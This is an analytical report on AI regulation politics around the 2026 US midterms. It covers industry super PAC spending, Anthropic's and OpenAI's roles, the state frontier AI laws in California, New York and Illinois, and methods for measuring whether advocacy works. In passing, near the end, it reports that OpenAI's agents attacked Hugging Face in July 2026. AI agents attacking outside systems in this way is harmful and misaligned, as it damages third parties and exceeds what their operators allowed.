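Democrats will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 members on the Democratic side. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trahan can probably get a stronger FRONTIER Act through the House without Obernolte, but she would then need other Republicans' help in the Senate.

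## Election spending and the industry's opposing campaign

Congress will decide on these bills in 2027, just after an election in which rival parts of the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars. Leading the Future, a political network that wants light federal rules, began in August 2025. Public First, which wants stricter ones, followed a few months later.

Election money can influence policy by affecting who wins seats in Congress or how sitting members behave. If a network spends millions against one candidate, other politicians may hesitate to sponsor a similar bill. If it spends a little on an incumbent who was going to win anyway, that member has a reason to listen to it. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, who thinks Leading the Future hoped to "intimidate" lawmakers into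 staying away from AI safety.

Leading the Future follows the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily in 2024 against candidates sceptical of the industry. Pigman (2026), in *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, notes that Josh Vlasto, a former Fairshake adviser, helps to run Leading the Future. The network has an easier task than its opponents because blocking a bill takes fewer votes than passing one.

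### What each kind of group may do

American tax and election law sets different limits for three kinds of organisation:

- A charity can educate the public and do a limited amount of lobbying. It can't support or oppose candidates.
- An advocacy nonprofit can lobby without limit and keep its donors secret. It can also campaign for candidates if this isn't its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending.
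- A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections and must name its donors. It can't give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them.

An advocacy nonprofit can give money to a super PAC, which then names the nonprofit as the donor. Voters can't see who gave the nonprofit the money.

Both networks combine super PACs with nonprofits. Leading the Future has a main super PAC, one affiliate for Democrats (Think Big), another for Republicans (American Mission) and a nonprofit called Build American AI. Public First has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and super PACs for each party.

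### Two networks and their advertisements

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones |
| Known donors | Investors at Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic, through the nonprofit; Dario Amodei; others undisclosed |
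| Reported midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress | 48 | 17 |

The spending and candidate numbers come from NDTV Profit. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) traces $100 million of Leading the Future's support to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of the networks.

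The Los Angeles Times found that both networks' advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI. A Public First affiliate told Utah Republicans that Trump had praised Representative Celeste Maloy, and Think Big told Oregon Democrats that Representative Val Hoyle stood up to drug companies. American Mission called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was to technology investment to "defeat China", according to Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026).

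One exception was Public First's planned advertising for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska about keeping AI chips from China, which Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*. But a voter couldn't have used the typical advertisement to judge anyone's AI policy, so these races are poor evidence of what the public thinks about regulation. The candidates, however, can easily find out who paid for the advertisements.

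### Why the totals disagree

Press reports put Leading the Future's funds at between $50 million and $140 million. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for that year. The larger figure covers the whole network. In April 2026, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported the network's claim that it had raised more than $140 million, but NDTV Profit describes that sum as "committed". Donors can withdraw commitments, and Brockman later backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million.

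Spending is just as hard to measure. The two networks' reported totals add up to $117 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the independent researcher Molly White. That total leaves out state races, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and advertisements by nonprofits that discuss an issue without asking for a vote. These omissions probably explain much of the gap, but Public First reported its own figure, and outsiders can't fully check it. The $79 million figure is safer to use for congressional races.

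Most of the money went into primaries, where each party picks its candidate. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used FEC records to count $50.7 million from the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. More than half of Public First's money went to one candidate in New York.

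Neither network was among the giants of the election. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

### What the win rates hide

After the election, NDTV Profit reported that 10 of Public First's 17 candidates (59%) and 41 of Leading the Future's 48 (85%) had won. Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled, so its final rate would be between 85% and 90%.

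A network can have a high win rate simply because it backed favourites. If it supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance, it should expect 42 of the 48 to win, or about 88%, even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy and says it rewards loyalty and improves the group's record.

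A fairer comparison uses only competitive races. In *Election results*, White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning to one side. Six races on her list have known results and received money from one of the two networks during the cycle.

| Race | Network | Its candidate | Its spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | Darline Graham (R) | $4.1 to $4.8 million | Lost |
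| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (R) | more than $500,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) | $263,000, in the primary | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | Manny Rutinel (D) | $600,000, against his opponent | Won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |

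On this count, Leading the Future won none of three and Public First won two of three, which reverses the ranking. Leading the Future could reasonably add Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat it backed in his primary. He isn't on White's list, but Miller and colleagues describe his district as hotly contested, and he won. Including him would give Leading the Future one of four.

These samples are far too small to show that one network spends its money better. Five of the six candidates in the table were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, and four of them lost, while the one Democrat won. Party therefore fits five of the six results, as many as the network does.

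Another widely quoted figure combines spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs. White found that they spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races called by the morning after the election, and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto groups spent about $64 million of that $74.7 million on one Senate race in Ohio, so the figure is weak evidence of how AI super PACs fared.

### Alex Bores

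In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores was a New York state assemblyman who had worked for the data company Palantir. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. He was running in a crowded Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan.

WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes an early advertisement that attacked the policy, warning of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Later advertisements turned to other issues. One, described by NBC News, attacked Bores over Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bores says he left Palantir because of that work, and Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's own backers, co-founded the company. Public First's affiliate replied with an advertisement about "right-wing billionaires"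 trying to buy the seat.

The attacks may have helped Bores at first. He was far from the lead when they started, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought that becoming the industry's first enemy had boosted his campaign. Leading the Future eventually spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost on 23 June, finishing second to Micah Lasher.

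The side that spent nearly twice as much lost, so money didn't decide the race by itself. Nobody knows whether Bores would have won if neither network had spent money on the race. Leading the Future gained little by having Lasher in the seat instead of Bores, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

The race may have worked better as a warning. A state legislator thinking about an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising, but can also see that Public First will pay for a defence. The warning also hurt the industry's own campaign. OpenAI employees objected strongly after the race, and Brockman withdrew his planned $25 million. In mid-October the investor Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future's super PAC, said he wouldn't give again.

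### South Carolina

Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent more supporting Senator Darline Graham than any other general election candidate. Graham was a Republican in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Much of the money arrived in the final weeks. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote, and Andrews will be the state's first Democratic senator in more than two decades.

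The industry's support may not have caused Graham's defeat. The Nation's *8 Takeaways From Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation* points out that Democrats also took Senate seats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, states Trump had won by double digits. Voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Andrews might have won without mentioning data centres, and Graham might have done even worse without the advertisements.

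The loss weakens the threat that makes this kind of spending useful. Politicians who side with the industry now have less reason to expect its money to protect them in a bad year. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, told NDTV Profit that lawmakers will fear being on the wrong side of voters more than the super PACs. He wants that to be true, but exit polls give lawmakers some reason to agree.

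### What the winners owe

The elections did put some people with strong views on AI into Congress. Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won a House seat. So did Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, after Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Both will know more about AI legislation than most of their colleagues.

Other winners are less predictable. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, said after the election that AI "could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails. Donalds backed state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. According to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, Think Big endorsed Representative Sam Liccardo but spent no money on him. In September he led the Democrats' letter demanding that Congress stay in session to pass AI safeguards.

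Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that Leading the Future also supported Representative Jay Obernolte, praising him as one of several "proven legislative champions". Obernolte co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, so the network doesn't oppose every sponsor of an AI bill. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which wants less money in politics, told WUWM that this kind of spending shapes "who is at the table" when Congress writes laws. A donor may still get a meeting with a member before a bill's text is final, even if the donor can't count on the member's vote.

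### The industry's case

Leading the Future says it supports sensible rules, including protections for children and privacy, but it objects mainly to states making them. Conflicting state requirements do burden companies, especially small ones, and a single state could in effect set policy for all the others.

The laws that Bores and Wiener wrote conflict less than this suggests, because a company could use much of the same paperwork for both. Build American AI has urged Congress to adopt the White House's framework, which would override state laws with light federal ones, but a strict federal law would also replace the patchwork with one standard.

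The industry also warns, as Trump and Johnson do, that heavy regulation would let China catch up. Restricting China's access to advanced chips would slow China without slowing American companies. But chip restrictions don't fully address the objection to a long pause, since a lead of a year or two would disappear if American developers stopped and Chinese ones didn't.

Delay does harm even without a foreign competitor. If AI speeds up the search for new drugs, some patients will die waiting for treatments that a faster industry would have found. These patients are easy to overlook because nobody can identify them, whereas a victim of a bad product can testify. How much this matters depends on the rule. A law that requires companies to report accidents doesn't keep medicine from anyone, but a freeze on frontier development might. Advocates of a freeze have to argue that the danger it prevents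 outweighs that loss.

The most hostile argument is that wealthy donors and companies have manufactured the alarm. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it. Donors do help fund the warnings, but surveys that no campaign paid for also show public unease, and Leading the Future itself depends on a few very rich people. The source of an argument's funding is a good reason to check the argument, but it can't establish whether AI systems are dangerous.

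### Anthropic's money

By September Anthropic had doubled its February gift to Public First Action, to $40 million. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made policy. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the nonprofit's total at $80 million, so half of the group's money came from a company that would be subject to the laws the group supports.

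This is a conflict of interest even if Anthropic believes everything it says about risk. Rules with high fixed costs can protect the biggest companies from new competitors. A $5 million audit, for example, would equal 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion and 5% for one that brings in $100 million. Bills that cover only the most expensive models avoid much of this problem, because few small companies train such models. Anthropic could still benefit if a law required procedures it already had and OpenAI lacked. White told WYSU (2026) that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two companies.

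Anthropic would have to obey these laws too, and an auditor could delay one of its releases. Its support for a bill is more convincing where the bill would place a burden on it that its rivals wouldn't share. Lawmakers can look for provisions that match Anthropic's existing practices suspiciously well, and ask smaller developers and independent researchers about them.

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the first $20 million it donated to influence federal elections. Neither organisation had corrected the many news stories that assumed otherwise. Transformer argues that the confusion helped Public First, because politicians who believed it had a rich company behind it could support regulation with less fear of Leading the Future.

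Even with the restriction, Anthropic's gift can help the nonprofit spend more on elections, because the nonprofit can use it for education and lobbying and save other donors' money for campaigns. The restriction makes the gift even more useful for this purpose. If the same condition applies to all $40 million and Public First Action spends it on education, the usual reading of the law would let the group spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. Without the gift, it could spend only half of those donors' money that way. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC side, where no such condition applied.

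Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, which campaigns against corporate influence, told The New Republic that he would rather none of these super PACs existed. Since they do, he would prefer that some of the money support regulation. Public First could make that position easier to defend by naming the donors behind the other $40 million, though the law doesn't require it to.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

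OpenAI has also put legal pressure on some advocacy groups. Elon Musk, one of its founders, sued to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional business. In 2025, as part of that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home. OpenAI requested information about Elon Musk, but it also requested Calvin's private messages about SB 53, the California bill Encode had co-sponsored. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that the company wanted to know who was funding it. Encode said Musk wasn't funding it. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, said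 publicly that the subpoenas didn't look good.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether its opponent in court was paying for supposedly independent criticism. Its demand for messages about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because the bill had nothing to do with the company's restructuring. Even if a subpoena turns up nothing, a small nonprofit has to pay legal fees and use staff time to respond. The subpoena may also make legislators and company employees more careful about what they tell the group, and publishing a list of donors wouldn't protect those conversations.

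## Tracing advocacy to changes in law

Encode, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed, was an official sponsor of SB 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted in September 2025. In California, a bill's official sponsors are the outside groups that propose it or help write and promote it. Encode clearly worked on the law, but California might have passed the same law without Encode's help.

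### How to test a claim of credit

A campaign's effect on a law is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(law passes with the campaign) − P(law passes without it)

If a bill had a 50% chance of passing with a campaign and a 40% chance without it, the campaign raised the bill's chance by ten percentage points. If the bill passes, the campaign will probably tell its donors that it got the law passed. Nobody can observe what the chance would have been without the campaign, so evaluators have to estimate it from indirect evidence.

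Credit is even harder to divide when several groups support the same bill. Suppose three groups back it and any two of them could have got it passed without the third. Taking away any one group changes nothing, so by this formula none of them had any effect, even though the bill would have failed if none of them had backed it. In that case it makes more sense to ask what the coalition achieved.

The order of events can rule out a cause, because a campaign that began after a legislator wrote a clause can't have inspired it. Shared wording can show where a clause came from, especially if it includes a number or definition that two drafters would be unlikely to choose independently. Legislators' explanations are useful too, but legislators usually prefer to credit experts rather than lobbyists, and lobbyists have the opposite bias. Evaluators then have to consider what else could have produced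 the same result.

The kind of achievement a group claims also matters. Meetings and signatures are outputs, which a group can increase by working harder. Bills and hearings are intermediate results, which require a legislator to act. Only enacted rules bind a company, and they may require little that it wasn't already doing.

### Four state bills

Three states have enacted frontier AI laws with similar wording after California's governor vetoed a stronger bill. The comparison below draws on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

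| Bill | Outside audits | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Incident reports | Maximum fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Yes | Yes | Required | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | No | No | Within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it | No | Yes | Within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Rewritten before taking effect |
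| RAISE Act, final version | No | No | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Yearly, from 2028 | No | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027, but safety plans and audits start in 2028 |

All three enacted laws make the largest developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They also require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger.

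### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Encode, Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety were the official sponsors of Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. Besides the audits and the release ban, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and created a state board to oversee them. Its opponents included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Covington & Burling's *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024) reports that members of California's congressional delegation made rare public appeals before the veto.

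Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it covered only the largest models, ignored whether people used them in risky settings, and lacked a basis in evidence. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He then asked a group of experts, co-led by Li and two others, to recommend rules. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener added their findings to SB 53 the following month, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

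Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, this time with Secure AI Project. Trade unions, Common Sense Media and the political arm of ParentsTogether supported it. The companies' positions changed more noticeably than the advocates' did. Dario Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because the bill's precise tests could quickly become outdated, but the company endorsed SB 53. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first large AI company to back the bill.

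Supporters also changed their argument. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to write companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. In a letter quoted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), supporters matched the bill's main provisions to recommendations from Governor Newsom's own experts, which made the bill harder for him to reject.

The letter also praised the attorney general's power to update which companies the bill covered, although Wiener had removed that power before the analysis came out. Anyone who uses such letters or votes to trace a law's wording has to check which version of the bill they refer to. The Senate approved SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May, before Wiener added the experts' recommendations. It approved the final version by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

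In early September, Wiener made further changes that the Assembly committee says were meant "to address opposition concerns". He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. He also raised the annual revenue threshold for the full rules from $100 million to $500 million. The governor's experts had emphasised independent evaluation, so their report can't be why he dropped the audits. Anthropic announced its endorsement three days after these amendments, but the timing doesn't prove that the amendments were the reason.

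Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 only partly explain why he signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers only the largest models, so his complaint about that probably wasn't decisive. His demand for evidence is a better explanation, because by then he had a report he had commissioned. SB 53 was also milder than SB 1047, and a major developer supported it. Any one of these changes might have been enough to persuade him.

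The advocates' best claim to credit is that the governor's veto of their bill led to his expert group. Newsom wrote that the bill, SB 1047, had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. Without it, he would have had much less reason to commission the report, and Wiener would have had no such report to build on. Advocates therefore probably deserve substantial credit for California having a frontier law at all, and industry pressure is the most likely reason the law is so mild.

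The law's effect on companies' behaviour is less certain. Anthropic (2025) says the law's requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already follow. Such a law has little effect at first, but it could matter later if competition tempts a company to abandon those practices.

### New York borrows California's text

New York legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, and Encode worked on it too. Bores's original memo called for a safety plan, an outside review of the plan, protection for employees who report risks, and disclosure of serious incidents. The legislature removed the outside review and the employee protections before it passed the bill in June 2025. According to MultiState, Bores said state labour law already covered most of what the employee protections would have done.

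In December, Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the whole bill and proposed replacing it with text almost identical to SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that AI companies and startups had been urging her to follow the California model. The industry argued that state rules should be uniform, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

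The sponsors negotiated some of their provisions back into the bill. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) credits them with restoring the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which also applies when a company reasonably believes one has occurred. The final law creates a state office to oversee AI developers and requires more detailed safety plans than California does. In exchange, the sponsors gave up the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and a threshold based on computing costs that would have covered some Chinese developers with little revenue.

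New York's statute contains wording from a California law that Encode had sponsored, but companies wanted that wording because it was weaker than the RAISE Act's. Its adoption is therefore not clear evidence of another success for Encode. Comparing the two states' laws can show where the wording came from, but not who wanted it in the new law or why.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 helped or hurt New York's bill. Without a California law to copy, Hochul might have signed something stronger. But MultiState says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if the sponsors refused her version, so SB 53 may have given both sides a text they could accept.

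### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same thresholds as the laws in California and New York, and the three legislatures are very unlikely to have chosen them all independently. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

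Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, also worked on the Illinois law. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, names the group's policy director, Scott Wisor, as one of the advocates who helped shape the law. It requires yearly independent audits, which legislators had dropped from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In January 2026, MultiState predicted that safety advocates would push for audits in future laws. Because that prediction came before the law, the audit requirement is better evidence of advocates' influence than a claim of credit made afterwards.

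The trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and only five legislators voted against it. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* quotes an Anthropic official who said the company was the first AI laboratory to support the bill. The companies' support may have helped the audit requirement pass, so advocates can't claim all the credit.

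The companies also had reasons of their own to support another state law. An OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that California, New York and Illinois could help create "a de facto national direction" by adopting similar rules. Companies that want uniform rules may support similar state laws even if no advocate has persuaded them that AI could escape human control.

The audits are also limited to checking whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good enough. Wisor points out that a company could do everything in its plan and still release something risky. He wants outside evaluators to help judge when a model is ready for release.

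Advocates secured some protection against a weaker federal law. Like the laws in California and New York, Illinois's SB 315 lets companies comply by following a similar federal standard that the state has approved. But under SB 315, the federal standard must also require audits at least as rigorous as the state's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Congress could still override the state law altogether.

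### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026, Newsom signed two more laws, both introduced in early 2025. LaCasse reports that SB 813 requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" by January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires the same agency to create a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered firms from selling audits covered by the law.

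These laws could help address TechNet's complaint about standards, although a California register won't determine who may audit in Illinois. Illinois's audits also start a year before California's register must be ready. Neither of the new California laws includes the shutdown requirement from SB 1047.

AI companies had reasons to like this approach, since it gives private organisations some of the work of checking models. In September, OpenAI said it supported state laws that strengthen "the broader AI safety ecosystem". That statement fits both laws, but it doesn't show that OpenAI lobbied for them or that they needed its support. If companies and advocates wanted the same laws, the laws' passage is weak evidence that advocates overcame the industry's resistance.

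### Other explanations for 2026

Lawmakers did far more about AI in 2026 than in earlier years. Advocates have cited this as evidence of their success, but several other things would also have increased the number of bills, hearings and public statements.

| Possible cause | Why lawmakers would do more | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Real AI incidents | They want to explain what went wrong and prevent it from happening again | A jump after July, even in offices that advocates hadn't contacted |
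| Warnings from company leaders and staff | They hear about the danger from people who build AI | A jump in September, with lawmakers quoting those people |
| Anger about data centres | They expect voters to reward action on AI | More activity where companies plan data centres, especially on electricity and water |
| Political ambition | They want attention for a popular cause | More activity among candidates for higher office, and less after the election |
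| Advocacy | They receive arguments, draft text and help | More activity in offices that advocates contacted than in similar offices that they didn't |

Suppose a group briefs 50 offices, and 15 of them (30%) then support an AI bill. If 30% of the offices it never contacted also supported one, the briefings probably made no difference, even though the group could report 15 successes.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, so the attack can't have caused the law. Earlier incidents might have contributed. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said people had already used AI to attack a municipal water utility, and he cited an AI-inspired mass shooting.

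The causes of federal activity in September are much harder to separate. Jacob Coxon's resignation reportedly prompted the Senate talks on a safety bill, and OpenAI emailed congressional offices the same week to urge them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". An office that had met ControlAI might also have heard from OpenAI, read about Coxon and taken calls about a data centre.

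Voters may also have mattered. Representative Bill Foster, who wants a select committee on AI, said AI is one of the top issues his constituents raise, perhaps the top one. He didn't say which part of AI worries them. If most of them are angry about electricity bills, a group campaigning against superintelligence can't take credit for their complaints.

Ambition is another plausible motive, but it does not rule out influence from advocates. Bores was running for Congress while he pressed Hochul to sign the RAISE Act, and Wiener also ran for Congress later. An ambitious legislator still needs a bill to sponsor, and an advocate who supplies one can influence what the legislator becomes known for.

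Advocates can also affect what lawmakers do after an incident. The attack on Hugging Face gave British MPs a reason to worry about AI, but ControlAI had already hired lawyers to write the bill that Alex Sobel introduced in September. Without ControlAI, Parliament might still have debated AI that month, but probably not that bill. Evaluators should ask whether lawmakers would have acted without advocacy, and also whether advocacy changed a proposal's timing or content.

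### Counting effort instead of effect

Counts of messages, signatures and media reach are measures of effort. Groups use these figures because they are available every month, while a law may take years to pass, and because donors need some way to compare groups.

Staff may start choosing work that improves the figures. They may arrange meetings with lawmakers who already agree, or write a statement so mild that almost anyone would sign it. They may ask thousands of supporters to send a prepared email instead of asking ten of them to visit a lawmaker's office. A group could report higher numbers every year without changing any lawmaker's vote.

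Enacted laws are a better measure of success, but they can also mislead. In October 2024, SB 1047 seemed to have achieved nothing, but a year later it looked like an important step towards SB 53. A donor who stopped funding every group that lost a vote might have abandoned that work too early.

A group can make its claims easier to check by writing down its expectations before a campaign starts. It could list the offices it hopes to influence, their current positions and the actions that would count as progress. It could also estimate each bill's chance of passing with and without the group's work. The estimates might be poor, but the group couldn't change them after the vote, and donors could see whether they were usually too optimistic.

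### Briefing offices in random order

A group can test its briefings more directly by choosing at random which offices to brief first. It could take 280 congressional offices that it hasn't yet contacted and pair them by party and committee. A coin toss would decide which office in each pair gets an invitation in the first three months. The other offices would get theirs later, so the group wouldn't have to exclude any.

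At the end of the three months, before inviting the second half, researchers would count how many offices in each half had co-sponsored a particular frontier AI bill. They could also count public statements about loss of control, as long as the people reading them didn't know which offices the group had invited. A new incident would affect both halves at about the same time, so it couldn't easily explain a difference between them.

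If 5% of uninvited offices would co-sponsor the bill anyway, and invitations raised that to 15%, the number needed in each half would be roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

A group that has already briefed staff at more than 90 congressional offices could do that, though it would need more advisers to do it in three months.

Some offices will decline the invitation. Researchers would still have to count them in the invited half, because the offices that accept are probably more interested to begin with. If half of the invited offices declined, a ten-point effect among those that accepted would shrink to about five points across the whole invited half. Each half would then need roughly 430 offices, or about 860 in total, which is more than Congress has. State legislatures have thousands of offices, which would be enough.

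Lawmakers also talk to one another. If invited offices persuaded some of those still waiting, the trial would underestimate the effect of the briefings. A group could reduce this problem by inviting whole legislative chambers in random order, but it would then need many more offices. Some briefings would also be too urgent to delay. If a committee is about to vote on a bill, the group should brief its chair immediately and leave that office out of the trial.

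A trial like this can't measure influence over one powerful person. Newsom decided whether SB 1047 and SB 53 became law, and Hochul forced New York's legislators to renegotiate a bill they had already passed. To find out what changed a governor's mind, evaluators would still have to compare drafts and dates and interview the people involved.
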